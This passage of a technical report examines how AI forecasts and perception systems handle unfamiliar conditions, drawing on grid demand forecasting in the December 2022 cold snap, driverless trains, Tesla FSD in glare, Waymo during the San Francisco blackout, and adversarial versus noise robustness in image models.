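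The usual target for forecast error is 3% or less, according to S&P Global. If PJM's errors averaged 3% and were normally distributed, a 90% interval around its forecast of 127,000 MW would end just below 135,000 MW, about 1,000 MW short of the actual peak. One miss is weak evidence of a problem, since a 90% interval should miss one day in ten, but several operators' forecasts missed in the same direction within two days, when spare power was scarce everywhere.

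The ERCOT figure is weaker evidence than the others because some of the error came from an ordinary software problem. An upgrade that month had made ERCOT's main forecasting system count the effect of holidays twice, and its backup relied on a single weather provider. New England's operator forecast its peak accurately. A spokesman said that in New England temperatures were closer to normal, which gave the software more past data to draw on, and fewer people heat with electricity.

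PJM told S&P Global that its model "had never seen the conditions" of 23 December. In some areas the temperature fell by 29 °F (16 °C) in 12 hours; the previous record was 22 °F (12 °C), in 2014. MISO found no December day in its historical data that came close to the temperatures it expected. Additional data from ordinary Decembers would not have filled this gap. Older data might have helped a little, because three years of data do not reach back to the cold of 2014, but those data would also have come from homes with older heating and appliances.

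However, PJM had met demand this high before. The peak was not among its ten highest in winter, and it almost exactly matched the level that planners had given a 50% chance of being exceeded that season. The model had not been trained on such a sudden fall in temperature on the Friday before Christmas. An alarm that checked only whether forecast demand was unusually high would not have sounded.

### Human judgement and fixed margins

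One could argue that the models' errors matter little, because operators do not rely on models alone. PJM's staff expected trouble and raised the forecast, and ERCOT's day-ahead forecasts are usually too high on purpose. PJM also entered 23 December with about 158,000 MW of capacity for an expected peak of 127,000 MW. The demand error used up about 9,000 MW of that 31,000 MW margin, and PJM did not have to cut off any customers.

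The objection is largely right about that outcome, but the staff's adjustment of 2,400 MW closed only about a fifth of the gap. When they prepared the forecast for 24 December, demand on the 23rd was running below forecast. They concluded that the holiday was reducing demand and would continue to, but demand then rose sharply. A forecast made early on the 23rd for 8 a.m. the next day was 8.62% too low, according to Sotkiewicz's presentation on PJM's performance. People also judge from past cases, and these staff had no more examples of such a day to draw on than the model did.

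The margin nearly ran out because the same cold also disabled power stations. PJM expected 5% to 10% of generation to fail in bitter cold. By 4 p.m. on the 23rd, more than 28,000 MW was out of service, partly because gas production had dropped far more than anyone had assumed. For part of the next two hours, PJM's fastest-acting reserve was below the required 1,667 MW. As in the earlier example of wind and demand, a margin calculated as if two errors were independent is too small when one cause produces both.

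PJM's operators already knew that the forecast was uncertain, so a warning would have added nothing. They needed to know how wrong it could be, and none of the methods above can reliably estimate that from data without any similar days, so the figure has to come from another source. In hindsight, PJM's seasonal peak forecast would have been a good choice. But preparing for the seasonal peak at every cold front would be expensive, and forecasts can also be too high. PJM overestimated demand during a winter storm in late January 2026, according to RTO Insider's *load forecast error*, a collection of news summaries.

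### Intervals that adapt

Adaptive versions of conformal prediction are designed to respond to change. They widen the interval whenever an outcome falls outside it and narrow it slightly whenever one falls inside. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) tested adaptive methods on simulated data whose average suddenly jumps. With a 90% target, the standard method's coverage fell to about 84%, while most adaptive methods stayed near 90%. *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* cites a study that raised the coverage of three price forecasts from between 52% and 72% to the intended 90%.

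An adaptive method can widen its prediction intervals only after they have missed the actual demand. *Conformal Prediction for Time-series Forecasting with Change Points* (2025) shows that one such method, applied to hourly electricity demand, gave intervals that were too wide at night and too narrow at the changes between day and night. A forecast whose intervals missed every hour of a week-long storm could still reach 90% coverage for the year by covering 91.8% of the other hours.

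*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) compared many methods on seven engineering datasets, none of which covered electricity demand. Coverage was close to its target on familiar data but fell far below it under the strongest shift, where no method that had to answer every case kept its intended coverage. This is a reason for grid operators to let the model decline to give an interval, so that staff know to use a margin from another source.

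### Foundation models

Foundation models for time series learn from large datasets from many fields, and forecasters can apply them to a new series with little or no further training. Their training data may include sudden collapses and spikes in other series, which could help them forecast demand during a storm or a lockdown.

Time-series foundation models do well on ordinary data. *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications* (2026) scored day-ahead forecasts with CRPS, a measure that equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single number. TimesFM, one of the models, scored 1.74% of nominal for demand, 2.13% for wind and 2.53% for solar power. However, the models had already seen these sites, so the scores are little guide to performance in unfamiliar conditions.

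Extreme conditions are harder to forecast. *$t_0$* (2026) tested two new models and several existing ones on Texas electricity prices from January 2024 to May 2026, a period with several winter storms. The new models' 80% intervals contained only 74% to 75% of prices and missed the most extreme spikes. TimesFM-3's intervals contained 82%, but this overall figure does not show how the model did in the storms. *Systematic Evaluation of TabPFN-TS and Chronos-2 for Zero-Shot Heat Load Forecasting* (2026) found that heat demand in Munich and Flensburg exceeded the upper end of Chronos-2's forecasts too often, so an operator who sized a reserve from that upper end would hold too little.

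A model's inputs also limit what it can predict. *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes forecasts that use only past demand from those that also use information such as the weather. A model that receives only past demand cannot account for a cold front arriving tomorrow, however much data it was trained on. If it also receives a weather forecast, its prediction depends on the accuracy of that forecast. In December 2022, the cold in Texas was deeper and arrived faster than the national weather models had predicted.

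### Data centres

AI data centres are a newer source of unfamiliar demand. Yao and colleagues studied 2021 measurements from a research cluster of 448 graphics processors. The cluster's power use averaged 31.2 kW and once changed by 28.3 kW within five minutes. Its power use followed hardly any daily pattern, so one day's demand was a poor guide to the next day's.

In mid-May, the number of processors in use rose from about 250 to about 350. Yao and colleagues trained a quantile model on data from March to June and tested it in August and September. For forecasts up to 24 hours ahead, its 90% intervals contained only 63.4% of outcomes. The rise made the intervals far too narrow, even though the training data included six weeks at the higher level.

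A correction based on the errors of the previous 14 days raised coverage to 87.3%. A neural network that received the previous 24 hours of data reached 87.6% without correction, probably because those data reflected the current level of use. Applying the correction to this network barely changed its coverage but widened its intervals, which made its reserve more expensive.

Good intervals for each hour were still not enough to set a reserve for the whole day, which has to cover the day's largest error. That error depends on how errors follow one another. When Yao and colleagues drew each hour's error independently, the simulated demand varied far more from hour to hour than real demand. The resulting reserve of 9.43 kW was larger than necessary, falling short 3.3% of the time against a target of 10%. Giving the simulated errors the same order as past errors reduced the reserve to 7.59 kW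 and the total cost by 10.6%.

The cluster never used more than about 66 kW, so these percentages may not hold for a commercial site thousands of times larger. Unbuilt sites have no past forecast errors to learn from. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (2026) also warns that planners can count the same project twice because developers' plans can appear in several regions' forecasts. PJM handles this with rules instead of a learned model, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026). It counts a large project due within three years only if the project has a service agreement or a commitment to build, and it discounts projects that are three to eight years away. PJM uses default values when it has no data on how much of its capacity a site will use or how quickly the site's demand will grow.

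## Driverless trains and cars in poor visibility and unfamiliar scenes

A driverless train has only seconds to respond to a doubtful prediction because it must stop within its sensor range, whereas a grid operator who distrusts a demand forecast usually has hours to arrange more reserve. Fog shortens the sensor range, and the train's model may not recognise an unusual object as an obstacle.

Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, propose a way to gather evidence that a driverless train is safe. Their example is the driverless regional train studied in safe.trAIn, a German research project. They list properties of machine learning that can endanger safety, such as inaccurate training labels or a lack of robustness. They then break each one down into goals for this train and give every goal a requirement that the evidence either meets or fails.

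### Altered photographs of a railway track

The example covers one component, the track detector, which labels every pixel of a camera image as track or not track. Its score is the number of pixels it correctly marks as track, divided by the number that are track, are marked as track, or both. If the track covers 1,000 pixels and the detector marks 1,000 pixels as track, 800 of them correctly, the score is 800/1,200, or 0.67.

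A detector can score highly and still make a dangerous error. If it misses only the most distant 50 of the 1,000 pixels, it scores 0.95, but a train travelling at speed has to detect obstacles in that distant part early.

Schnitzer and colleagues divide the causes of poor robustness into malicious and natural ones. Malicious causes include placing patterns in the camera's view and making small changes to the pixels.

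The researchers leave attacks out of the tests. The project's risk analysis found a negligible likelihood that someone would design adversarial examples against the train. The researchers also say that even academics question the benefit of testing and hardening models against such examples. The only evidence they require is a written argument for the exclusion, approved by a team with expertise in safety, AI and railways.

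The exclusion is defensible, since anyone who wants to stop a train can put a heavy object on the track without knowing anything about neural networks. But an attack could become more likely after approval, for example if hundreds of trains started using the same detector, and the team would then have to reconsider its argument.

For natural causes, Schnitzer and colleagues start from the train's operating conditions. They derive six kinds of disturbance: sensor noise, difficult lighting, dirt or defects on the lens, bad weather, partly hidden objects and geometric changes to the image. Real photographs of all these are scarce, so they propose altering ordinary ones, for example by changing the brightness and contrast to imitate different lighting. For each condition i, they require

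performance on the images for condition i ≥ threshold for condition i

Experts set each threshold according to how likely and how severe the condition is. Separate thresholds prevent good results in sunshine from making up for bad ones in fog. But the thresholds do not cover combinations of conditions, and low sun on a dirty lens may be much worse than either alone. The paper gives no threshold values or test results because it is meant to illustrate the method.

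The list of conditions may also be incomplete, so Schnitzer and colleagues ask for a separate search for unknown weaknesses. A darkened daytime photograph also lacks the headlights and reflections that a real night photograph would show. Schnitzer and colleagues propose checking that the model scores similarly on real and artificial images, and that both produce similar activity inside the network. Both checks need some real images of the condition, which are scarce.

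### What safe.trAIn could not demonstrate

The project's goal was to make the train as safe overall as one with a human driver. In the keynote talk *safe.trAIn*, Zeller (2025) translates this into a target of missing about 1% of the obstacles and people the system should detect.

Demonstrating a rate this low takes many tests. If the true miss rate were 1%, the system would have a 5% chance of detecting the obstacle in all of 299 independent tests (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05). The project would therefore need 299 tests without a miss, or 473 with one miss, to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. Reaching the same confidence for each of six conditions would take about 1,800 tests without a miss. Regional trains rarely encounter obstacles, so engineers would have to stage or simulate nearly all of these tests.

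To reach the target, the project's design combines cameras with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and pairs learned detectors with a conventional one. Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of obstacles. If their misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle only 1% of the time. But suppose a tenth of encounters happen in fog, where each detector misses 55% of obstacles, compared with 5% in clear weather. Each still misses 10% overall, but both miss the same obstacle in 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² = 3.25% of encounters, more than three times the target.

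The project also developed a runtime monitor called PROWL to detect unfamiliar objects. It stores typical features of every object listed in the operating conditions and flags anything that does not match. In Zeller's example, it flagged a shopping cart and a signal box, neither of which was on the list. A driverless train should react to a shopping cart on the track, but a signal box beside the track is normal, so an incomplete list would cause many false alarms.

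Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, consider existing methods sufficient for robustness. However, they could not show that the gap between artificial and real images was harmless, or that the detector was reliable in rare cases. They write that this would also require a reliable way to detect unfamiliar scenes during operation, so the PROWL examples illustrate the monitor but do not prove that it is reliable. The project did not address the requirement to control aleatoric, epistemic and domain uncertainty, the three kinds that Brando and colleagues distinguish.

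These gaps also weaken the finding on robustness. Schnitzer and colleagues count altered photographs as artificial data, so a robustness test that uses them is convincing only to the extent that they resemble real fog or rain. The project could not demonstrate that resemblance.

The safe.trAIn partners validated their system concept in a virtual test field, according to DIN, the German standards institute. A later project, AutomatedTrain, has used a real train. Railvolution's *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel* (2026) reports a demonstration in Berlin on 8 September 2026. The project covers passenger-free trips to and from sidings at no more than 40 km/h, according to Digitale Schiene Deutschland, the German rail digitalisation programme. It therefore provides little evidence about passenger trains at full speed.

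### Tesla's cameras in glare and dust

Road vehicles already use similar technology on public roads. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes, but a human driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. It perceives the road through cameras alone. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it added software designed to detect when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver.

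The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. NHTSA initially asked whether FSD could detect such conditions and respond appropriately. It closed this first phase on 18 March 2026 with nine crashes on its list, one of them fatal. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses to NHTSA revealed further crashes in which FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

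A late alert is almost useless at high speed. Suppose a car travels at 30 m/s (108 km/h) towards a stationary vehicle. A driver who needs two seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² covers 60 metres before braking and 75 metres while braking. The alert must come at least 135 metres before the obstacle, which is four and a half seconds away at that speed, and earlier still if the driver is distracted.

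Glare also makes the fault hard to notice from the model's output. If the sun washes out the car ahead, the detector may report no vehicle, as it would on an empty road. The monitor has to detect that the image contains too little information to support that output.

NHTSA has now begun an engineering analysis, a more detailed phase that covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. The agency is assessing whether the system can detect degraded vision and alert the driver in time to respond. It will also examine updates to the warning software and six more recent incidents that may be related. Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site, reports that such an analysis typically takes up to 18 months and is usually the last step before NHTSA closes a case or seeks a recall. This one appears to be still open and would reach 18 months in September 2027.

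Tesla reported the fatal November 2023 crash on 27 June 2024 and began work on an update to the warning software the next day. Tesla's analysis found that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes, but Tesla did not claim that it would have prevented them. When NHTSA opened the new phase, it did not know when Tesla had installed the update or in which vehicles.

The nine crashes do not show how often the warning fails, because NHTSA looked for crashes and so left out any drive on which the warning worked and the driver took over safely. NHTSA also believes that gaps Tesla described in its data may have led to under-reporting. The two summaries do not establish what caused each crash. The glare may have completely hidden the car ahead in the image, or the model may have missed a car that was still visible. In either case, an attentive driver might have braked without an alert.

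### Clear images of unfamiliar scenes

When glare hides a car ahead, the problem is the image, since cars are among the most familiar sights in driving. A shopping cart on a railway line may be perfectly visible, but the model may have had no examples of one to learn from.

| | Clear image | Degraded image |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar scene | Car ahead in daylight | Car ahead hidden by glare |
| Unfamiliar scene | Shopping cart on a railway line | Shopping cart on a railway line in fog |

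Glare mainly raises aleatoric uncertainty, which another sensor, such as radar, might reduce. An unfamiliar object, such as a shopping cart, mainly raises epistemic uncertainty. Radar might detect the cart but would not enable the model to recognize it.

Poor visibility and unfamiliarity overlap when a model trained on few images with glare has to process one. The glare hides part of the scene, and the model has had too few examples to detect that information is missing, so it may assign high confidence to a wrong answer.

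Roadworks can make a scene unfamiliar even in good visibility, because they change the usual road layout. In November 2026, California ordered the robotaxi company Waymo to stop driving on freeways, and the company linked the order to recent encounters with construction zones, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026).

### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

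Waymo's best-documented difficulty with an unusual situation came on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Many traffic lights went dark, and Waymo vehicles stopped in the street with their hazard lights on.

Waymo designs its vehicles to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a vehicle may also send a request to a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go. The company introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was smaller. On the day of the power cut, its vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights, but so many requests arrived at once that replies were delayed, and some waiting vehicles added to the congestion.

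Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Some lights were dark by noon, but the vehicles had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal, and at about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its taxi service. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its vehicles spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the vehicle drove on by itself. Staff had to retrieve the vehicle in the remaining cases.

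Not all of these stops were at dark traffic lights. Waymo says the total may include stops caused by congestion, other drivers' erratic behaviour and routine traffic. It also notes that nobody can be sure the remote help was necessary without an expert review of each stop.

A single dark traffic light was evidently familiar to the vehicles, since they drove through thousands, but having so many dark at once was not, and this strained the remote staff. Poor visibility may also have contributed. The requests rose at about sunset, which in San Francisco is just before 5 p.m. in late December, and an unlit traffic light is harder to see on an unlit street than in daylight. Evening traffic could also explain the rise, and Waymo does not say how many requests came from each kind of intersection.

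### When many vehicles need help at once

It is sensible for a single uncertain vehicle to wait for a remote employee. If the employee replies in a few seconds, the short delay is worth it to avoid a collision. But this works only if few vehicles need help at the same time, and a power cut affects all the vehicles in an area at once.

Suppose ten employees each handle one request a minute. On a normal day two requests arrive each minute, and every vehicle gets an immediate answer. During a power cut, 12 requests arrive each minute, only 20% more than the employees can handle. After an hour 120 vehicles are waiting, and the next one will wait 12 minutes, long enough to block an intersection. A test with one vehicle at one dark traffic light would not reveal this problem.

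Blocked intersections can then cause more requests. In a commentary on the power cut, the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School observes that some robotaxis were blocking others. Employees who treat each vehicle separately may clear one to proceed before moving the one blocking it.

The city's emergency services also had to wait for Waymo's staff. City dispatchers made 31 calls to the company's hotline for emergency workers, and one of them lasted 53 minutes, according to SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). According to the city's records, a stopped Waymo vehicle delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another vehicle blocked a fire engine on its way to a fire. The city counted 42 incidents involving driverless vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday.

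SFMTA warns against drawing strong conclusions from these figures. The power cut alone caused many delays, and city staff were too busy to record every incident. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped taking new passengers, so the suspension did not clear the streets immediately.

Waymo has since introduced an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. Waymo can also mark an area as having no power, so that vehicles there send fewer requests. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes some human checks. If the marked area includes streets that still have power, a vehicle that fails to detect a red light might be more likely to treat it as dark.

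Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, instead calls for backup remote staff to handle large failures (Cyprus Mail, *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026). Unlike the blackout marking, extra staff would help with overload from any cause, not just blackouts. But a large enough earthquake could overwhelm any staff a company can afford, and could also cut the connection to them. The vehicles therefore also need a safe fallback for when remote staff don't respond, such as pulling over out of the way of traffic.

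### Late answers or lost connections

The vehicles' connection to their base may already have failed in December. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut had disabled mobile networks as well as traffic lights. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that the vehicles lost contact with their base when the 5G network failed. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argues there that the vehicles could have pulled over without a connection but that regulators required them to have one. Waymo's account of the power cut in its filing attributes the delays to the volume of requests and does not mention lost connections.

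The published figures do not show whether Waymo had too few remote employees to handle the requests. CBS News reports that about 70 are on duty at any time across the whole fleet. Even if all 7,000 crossings took place between noon and 6 p.m. and each led to a request, that would be about 19 requests a minute. Seventy employees could keep up if each request took less than about three and a half minutes and no other city needed them. The overload could still have come from a short peak, slow handling or demand elsewhere, but Waymo has not published the number of requests or how long they took. More staff would not have helped any vehicles that had lost their connection.

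Waymo at first refused to say how many vehicles had stopped, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It later disclosed the totals, but San Francisco still had no access to the duration and location of each stop when the city replied in February 2026. Those details would show whether the stops clustered at dark intersections or in places with poor mobile coverage.

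They might also have helped the city prepare for later events. After Waymo vehicles contributed to gridlock during the 2026 Fourth of July celebrations, the mayor asked for statewide standards for driverless vehicles in emergencies and at major events, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

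## Whether protection against attack also protects against noise

The safe.trAIn engineers planned to test their track detector on altered photographs but not against attacks. If one kind of test could replace the other, a project like this would need only one. A model that withstands the worst disturbance of a given size also withstands every other disturbance of that size, which is a reason to choose the attack test. But this reasoning doesn't cover most natural disturbances, because they are far larger than the attacks researchers train and test against.

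### Adversarial training

The usual defence against small attacks is adversarial training, which looks for the weights θ that solve

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over all δ no larger than ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The part after the colon is the adversarial risk. Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so the training program approximates it. For each training image, the program calculates how the loss responds to each input number, shifts every number slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and trims any change that exceeds the budget. It repeats these steps for several rounds. This search for the worst change is called projected gradient descent (PGD). The program then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered image.

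*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods on seven image datasets. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that each of three versions of one network classified correctly. The attack column uses AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, and the noise is random within the stated percentage of the brightness range.

| Training | No disturbance | Attack | Noise up to 3% | Noise up to 8% | Noise up to 12% |
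|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9 | 0 | 92.6 | 72.3 | 44.6 |
| With random noise | 94.2 | 0 | 93.3 | 85.6 | 66.4 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8 | 46.3 | 83.5 | 82.1 | 79.5 |

Adversarial training lowered the network's accuracy on undisturbed images by 11 percentage points, which roughly tripled its errors. Each pass through the training data also took 30 seconds instead of three. But the network withstood nearly half of the attacks, and noise hardly affected it.

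Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves robustness to noise "for free", and suggest that separate methods for noise may have little practical use. However, their noise scores count only images that the model classifies correctly without noise. To correct for this, each score in the table is multiplied by the model's ordinary accuracy. After this correction, the adversarially trained network scores lowest of the three in weak noise and overtakes the noise-trained network only in the strongest noise.

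Even that lead depends on which noise engineers train with. A network trained on Gaussian (bell-curve) noise reached 79.6% in the 12% column, about the same as adversarial training, while keeping an ordinary accuracy of 93.3%. When the test noise was also Gaussian, adversarial training still led at the strongest noise level, by 76.7% to 65.8%. If a plant's sensors are only slightly noisy and nobody attacks them, noise training looks like the better choice.

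Protection carries over mainly from attack to noise. Training with random noise left the network defenceless against attack. Likewise, in the grid experiments by Pan and colleagues, training against a learned adversary also helped against random line cuts, but training on random cuts did not help against the adversary.

As a compromise, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* recommends training a model to withstand all but a small share of disturbances, and claims that this needs much less computation than adversarial training. But when Zhang and colleagues tested a method of this type, which trains on the most harmful of a sample of random disturbances, it took twice as long as PGD training and still scored zero under AutoAttack. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) reports better results in random noise than PGD training and several other methods, with a slight loss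 under attack. This weakens the suggestion that noise needs no methods of its own.

### What errors in noise reveal about attacks

In 2019, researchers at Google made the best-known case that the two problems are really one. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, started from a linear classifier. Suppose Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on every input makes it err at a rate μ. The distance from the undisturbed input to the nearest error is then

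d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For μ = 1%, Φ⁻¹(μ) is −2.33, so with σ = 0.1 the nearest error is 0.23 away. In a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 numbers, the noise itself has a typical length of 0.1 × √3072 = 5.54. An error rate of only 1% in such noise therefore implies that a change about 24 times shorter can fool the classifier.

Neural networks are not linear, but when Ford and colleagues searched for the nearest errors of several image networks, most were about as far away as the formula predicts. They also used a theorem that holds for any classifier: if the error rate in noise is μ (below one half), at least half of the noisy images lie within −σ Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The theorem applies to noisy images, so it does not give the distance from a clean image to its nearest error.

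A bad result in a noise test is therefore also a bad result for security, but a good result is much less informative. To raise the limit in the theorem from 0.23 to 0.5, the error rate in noise has to fall from one in a hundred to about one in 3.5 million, which few test programmes could demonstrate. Even then, 0.5 is only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest error, which may be much closer. The standard network in the table, for example, kept 98% of its correct answers in weak noise but none under attack.

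Noise tests can still expose a bad defence with little effort. Ford and colleagues examined several published defences that seemed to work only because they made attacks harder to find, and none of them improved performance in Gaussian noise. But the test is not infallible, because one network for handwritten digits did become more robust to small attacks without performing any better in noise.

### Certified bounds

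An attack test can miss the worst change, so accuracy under attack is an upper bound on a model's true robust accuracy, as *LiST* (2026) explains. A certificate gives a lower bound, because it proves that no change within a given radius can alter the answer. If engineers can certify 40% of the test inputs and the model withstands attack on 55%, its true robust accuracy is between the two, and a safety argument can rely only on the 40%. Meyers (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, finds that common robustness metrics are poor indicators of how models perform against real attackers.

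One way to certify a model uses its Lipschitz constant K, the most that the score can change per unit of change in the input. If the score is a distance s from the threshold, no change shorter than s/K can make it cross. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) describes how to bound K for a deep network by bounding each layer separately and multiplying the results. The product can be far above the true K. If each of 20 layers can stretch a change by at most 1.5, the bound is 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, even if no change is stretched by 1.5 at every layer.

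*A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) reports bounds above 50,000 for a standard type of network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. With a margin of 10, such a bound certifies a radius of at most 0.0002.

Hu and colleagues avoid most of this slack by using layers that preserve the length of any change, so K is at most 1. Most earlier networks of this kind had at most 32 million weights and did poorly on large datasets. Their new networks have one to two billion weights and improved certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8% at a radius of 1.

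Certification also tends to lower ordinary accuracy, because a score that changes slowly makes similar inputs harder to separate. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) shows that designers can choose the balance between accuracy and certified robustness during training. Its networks label every pixel, as the railway track detector does.

The certified radii are small. *LDLT $\mathcal{L}$-Lipschitz Network* (2025) reports certified accuracy at four radii from 36/255 to 1. On a CIFAR-10 image with brightness scaled from 0 to 1, a change of length 36/255 spread evenly over all the colour values shifts each by 0.65 of a brightness step, less than an 8-bit image can record. A radius of 1 allows about 4.6 steps each. A single dead pixel that turns from black to white changes each of its three colour values by 1, for a total length of √3, or 1.73, which is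 outside even the largest of these radii.

Ordinary noise can also exceed the certified radius without doing harm. The alarm score with 10,000 features has a certified radius of 0.5. Its sensor noise has a typical length of 10 but causes a false alarm only once in 3.5 million readings. When noise exceeds the radius, engineers need other evidence to determine whether the model is safe.

Another method, randomized smoothing, derives a certificate from performance in noise. The system classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a majority vote. If a share p of all possible noisy copies get the winning answer, no change shorter than σ Φ⁻¹(p) can overturn the vote. With p = 99% and σ = 0.1, the radius is again 0.23. Here a good result in noise protects against attack, but only if the deployed system takes the vote every time, because a single run of the model has no such guarantee. The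 certificate also has a small chance of being wrong, because engineers estimate p from a sample.

### Fog, blur and contrast

Weather changes an image very differently from random noise. ImageNet-C, the standard test for such changes, applies fog, frost, blur, noise and other corruptions to photographs at five levels of severity. Ford and colleagues tested their networks on this benchmark and on a CIFAR-10 version of it. Adversarial training and noise training both raised average accuracy across the corruptions, but considerably lowered accuracy on images with fog or low contrast. On CIFAR-10 images with the most severe loss of contrast, the standard network was right 85.7% of the time and the adversarially trained one 55.3%.

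One plausible explanation is that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore small differences in brightness. In fog, the difference between an obstacle and the track may be just as small. If this is right, adversarial training could make a railway detector worse in fog, where it is already weakest.

On ImageNet, noise training raised average accuracy over all corruptions from 45.0% to 52.6%, but this average hides a drop in fog from 60.0% to 54.0%. The gain in Gaussian noise also depended on the file format. It was 27 percentage points on images altered in memory but less than 4 on the benchmark's published JPEG files. At the most severe noise level, the noise-trained network was 57% accurate on the images altered in memory and only 10% accurate on the JPEG files, although people can hardly see the difference between the two versions. Engineers therefore need to test with the same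 compression that the train's cameras will use.

These networks are now old, and recent evidence does not settle whether adversarial training still harms performance in fog. The main noise experiments by Zhang and colleagues use three kinds of random noise but no weather effects. More recent work on corruptions has mostly studied large pretrained models that were not adversarially trained against small changes.

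Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models on random changes, geometric masks, inserted objects, changes of artistic style and ImageNet-C. They call all of these changes attacks, but most are closer to what this report calls natural perturbations, because they do not depend on the model being tested. The best model, DINOv2-G, changed from a right answer to a wrong one in 10.3% of cases on average. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a drop of 13.4 percentage points in this failure rate, and a tenfold increase in training data with a drop of 3.2 points. Larger models also tended to have more training data, so part of the effect attributed to one may be due to the other.

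*DINOv3* (2025) reports that its model, a newer one in the same family, has the best ImageNet-C result among the models it compares. Severe noise is still difficult for some widely used models. *SwordBench* (2026) finds that CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, visibly degrades once Gaussian noise reaches the third of five severity levels.

Better and larger models thus seem to cope with many natural disturbances without adversarial training. Zimmerli and colleagues did not run attacks that use a model's gradients to search for small harmful changes, so their results provide little evidence of how well these models resist attack.

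Training on one natural disturbance does not reliably help with another either. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) trained some models further on blurred images and others on noisy ones. Each group improved on its own kind of corruption and hardly changed on the other. Similarly, Zimmerli and colleagues trained a network on images partly covered by geometric masks, and it handled new mask shapes but not new colours.

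### The nearest error and the likely error

Most infrastructure models take input from a few dozen sensors rather than thousands of pixels. In *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, Scher and Trügler (2022) show that ranking predictions by their distance to the nearest adversarial example can give the wrong order of robustness to such perturbations. An engineer who used this ranking to send the least robust predictions to a human could therefore send the wrong ones.

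Suppose an alarm sounds when a temperature reaches its limit. One machine is 1 °C below the limit, and its sensor's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 °C. Another is 2 °C below, but its old sensor's errors have a standard deviation of 1 °C. The second machine's reading is twice as robust when measured by distance from the limit, but noise will set off a false alarm on it about once in 44 readings, compared with about once in 3.5 million on the first.

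The shape of the boundary also affects the chance of a false alarm. If a pressure reading on the second machine is also two standard deviations below its own limit, and the errors are independent, that chance rises from 2.3% to 4.5%, even though the distance to the nearest limit, measured in standard deviations, has not changed.

Scher and Trügler therefore estimate the probability directly. They model how the inputs to one prediction could be wrong, draw many disturbed versions, and count how many leave the answer unchanged. This requires no access to the model's internals. On two standard datasets, one of flower measurements and one of radar signals, the ranking by probability partly differed from the ranking by distance.

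In Scher and Trügler's most realistic test, a small neural network uses ten weather variables from a reconstruction of past weather to predict whether visibility at Graz airport in Austria is below 10 km. The reconstruction includes ten slightly different versions of each hour, which they used to estimate how uncertain each variable was and how the errors varied together. Many predictions were almost certain to stay the same under these errors, and every prediction had at least a 0.5 probability of doing so.

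That last finding offers limited reassurance, because the probability can never be below 0.5 if the boundary between the two answers is straight and the noise is symmetrical. An answer that changes in 40% of cases would also pass this test. The method measures only whether an answer is stable, not whether it is right. Ten versions are also too few to estimate how ten variables vary together, because the estimate will always show no error in at least one combination of them. The model may therefore be less stable than the results suggest.

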